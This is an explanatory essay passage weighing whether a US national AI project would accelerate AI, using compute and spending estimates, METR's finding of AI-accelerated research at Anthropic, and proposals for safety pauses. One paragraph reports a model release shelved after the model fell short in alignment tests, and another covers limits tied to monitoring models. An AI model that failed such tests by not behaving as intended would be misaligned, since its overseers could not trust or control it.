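Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above 1/9 (about 11 percent). Governments would therefore need only a little trust in each other. But this result depends on racing alone being worth only 2 points. If it were worth 9, each state would need to think the other was more likely than not to hold back. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better.

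The disagreement is therefore mostly about what the winner would get. Katzke and Futerman think victory would be nearly as dangerous as defeat. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would handle the dangers well, but he trusts it more than he trusts competing companies. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues also argue that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. If they are right, governments that took superintelligence seriously might slow its development.

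### Epoch AI's estimate of a two-year gain

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI how much computing power a national project could bring together by the end of 2027. At its peak the Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP, equal to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.8 percent during Apollo, equal to $244 billion. The calculation for the larger budget has four steps:

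1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware.
2. In the first year, each dollar of hardware can do 22 billion operations a second, and this improves by 30 percent a year. The total is 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 22 billion, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second.
3. Less precise arithmetic doubles the chips' speed, but in practice they achieve only 40 percent of their maximum. That leaves about 1.4 × 10²² operations a second.
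4. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips do about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

By Berg and Ho's figures, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train, so the project's model would use more than 5,000 times as many.

Berg and Ho's second estimate, based on NVIDIA's sales, was the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho did not expect the power requirement to stop the project, because the United States already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government can legally put its own orders first.

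Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could bring training runs of this size forward by about two years. Roughly one of those years came from pooling separate companies' chips under one organisation. This would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, or about a year's growth, since training runs were growing about fourfold a year. The $244 billion was also close to the $230 billion a year that they expected American buyers to spend on AI hardware anyway. Much of the estimated gain therefore came from concentrating chips that companies were going to buy.

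### The same budget against 2026 spending

An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion would have roughly doubled what the four largest American spenders invested in 2024. They expect to invest about $730 billion in 2026, so the same amount would add only a third.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This makes it possible to convert extra money into time. If public money multiplies total spending by f, the years gained are

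log f / log 2.5.

For an extra third, f is 1.33 and the gain is 0.31 years, or nearly four months.

| Extra public spending a year | Increase over the four companies' spending | Time gained in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| $122 billion (Manhattan Project's share of GDP) | 17% | 2 months |
| $244 billion (Apollo's share of GDP) | 33% | 4 months |
| $1 trillion | 137% | 11 months |

Spending the same $244 billion in 2024 would have gained about nine months. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) predicted that spending on AI data centres worldwide would be $600 billion in 2026. If we use that figure instead of the company totals, the gain from an Apollo-sized budget rises to only four and a half months.

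All these gains depend on manufacturers being able to supply the extra chips. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years and a new advanced factory takes four to five. Until that work was finished, the government would partly be outbidding companies for the same chips. The missile programmes of the 1960s did not have this problem, because the chip industry had hardly any other customers.

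Pooling computing power would still add more than money. Dean expected the largest AI companies each to use 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power by the end of 2027. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States. A project that took the entire US share would have about four times as much as the largest company. If the leading company's computing power grows 3.4 times a year, as Dean predicted, that fourfold difference equals about 14 months of growth.

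But taking every chip would mean shutting down the services that companies sell. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in late summer, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary of an annual industry report. If that income stopped, investors would have much less reason to pay for the next round of data centres. A more realistic project would take only some of the chips and gain less.

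### Why more computing power does not bring an equal gain in ability

Recent models have improved using far less than 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho put the largest known training run in mid-2025 at about 4 × 10²⁶. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶. A reader's reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Mythos was plausibly among the first models large enough to make use of 10²⁷. The imagined national project would still use over 100 times as much.

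Better training methods explain much of the progress. Companies first train a language model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does this. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on an index of general ability, compared with 149 for o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on a similar index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies turned to models that reason before answering. A national project that had put all its resources into scaling up text prediction could have missed much of this gain.

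Large training runs also need smaller ones first, to show that a new design works. Berg and Ho suggest this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they still have to see the result of one experiment before choosing the next. The project might also need ideas that nobody has had yet, much as Strategic Computing's applications needed components that did not exist.

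Construction slows things down too. Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using the result:

| Main obstacle | Investment in computing | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Building a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
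| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A government could shorten some of these delays by speeding up permits and paying for construction in advance. But much of the possible improvement may not need a government. The private company xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically took one to two years.

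### AI that speeds up AI research

Late in 2026 there was strong evidence of another source of speed, the help AI was giving to AI researchers. Staff from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying the size of this effect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, and reports METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

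The evidence has two weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the information METR found most useful, partly to avoid helping competitors. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which might mean Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested. But even 1.4 would be a large change, and it happened without a national project.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research work. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods. If training runs grow at the usual pace, researchers must find better methods two to three times as fast. They also need chips to test their ideas. If labour L and experimental computing power C matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

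√(L × C).

Tripling that rate with the same chips requires a ninefold increase in L. Faster progress also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks AI may now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that the figure is about 12.

If pooling gave researchers four times as many chips for experiments and the staff stayed the same, the same formula suggests they would at first find better methods twice as fast, since √4 is 2. That could be worth more than one giant training run. But merging the companies would also end their separate searches, some of which would have found ideas that the merged team missed.

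Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's findings to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They estimate that the use of AI now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it was historically. That adds about eight months' worth of progress a year, twice the gain in computing power from an Apollo-sized budget. They all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Their simpler methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecast relies heavily on one company's partly secret data, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

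If the forecast is right, new public data centres would come too late to matter much, because a government that ordered them in early 2027 would usually not have them until 2028 or 2029. It could pool existing chips sooner, but only by taking them from companies whose research was already speeding up.

### Preventing a slowdown

Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Rivalry may matter more by preventing one than by adding money.

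AI progress could slow because investors usually want to see profits from one data centre before paying for a much larger one. In 2025 Epoch AI predicted that this caution and longer construction times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. A government afraid of China might save years by continuing to pay after private investors stopped. As of November 2026 there was no sign of the slowdown, and new computing capacity was still growing by a factor of 2.5 each year.

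Companies or governments could also choose to slow down for safety. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI made this decision even though Chinese models were only months behind American ones. But it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers did not wait long.

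Some people want a much longer delay. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano also called for a pause until safety and security are much better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on measures such as loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared limits but warned that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning.

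Suppose American companies would pause for twelve months if they had no foreign rival, but for only three because Chinese models are three months behind. Fear of China would then bring later models forward by nine months without any extra spending. That is more than double the gain from $244 billion a year. But competition among American companies might account for some of those nine months, since each would also worry that the others might not pause.

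A company that holds back a model's release can still use the model for research, so its next model may arrive just as soon. Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did so, AI could advance quickly while the public got little benefit, as happened with Colossus.

A pause that included China would need a way to check compliance. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. The figures for Claude weaken their case. At 40 percent of maximum speed, about 29,000 H100 chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, which is little more than a third of the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site. Inspectors who looked only for enormous training runs could therefore miss a model as capable as some of 2026's leading ones. A superintelligence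 project might still need far more chips for experiments, which would be harder to hide.

### How a national project could lose time

Merging several companies would take time. Six months spent moving staff and combining their software would cancel the four-month gain from an Apollo-sized budget, and almost half the gain from pooling all American chips. A government project could also be slow to start. In Aschenbrenner's own example, Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, but the United States did not launch a full-scale project until December 1941.

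Secrecy would slow research more. Aschenbrenner expects researchers to face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Katzke and Futerman think such conditions might deter the best people from joining. In Cotra's formula, the pace of research varies with the square root of the number of staff, so losing a quarter of them would slow research by only about 13 percent. The slowdown would be much greater if those who left had the best ideas. Secrecy would also stop outsiders from improving on the project's methods.

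Military requirements could take chips and researchers away from general AI, especially if the Pentagon wanted a working weapon by a fixed date. Aschenbrenner expects military uses to come first and civilian ones to flourish later. A single project could also commit most of the country's computing power to a bad choice like ARPA's preference for symbolic AI.

On these figures, a project that only added money would probably bring general AI forward by a few months at most. One that pooled chips successfully might gain up to a year, while a badly run one could set American AI back.

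Spying could help the other side catch up. Lifland and colleagues think that if an AI researcher were built in the near future, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma, because better security would give China more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could slow AI in both countries by far more than a national project would speed it up.
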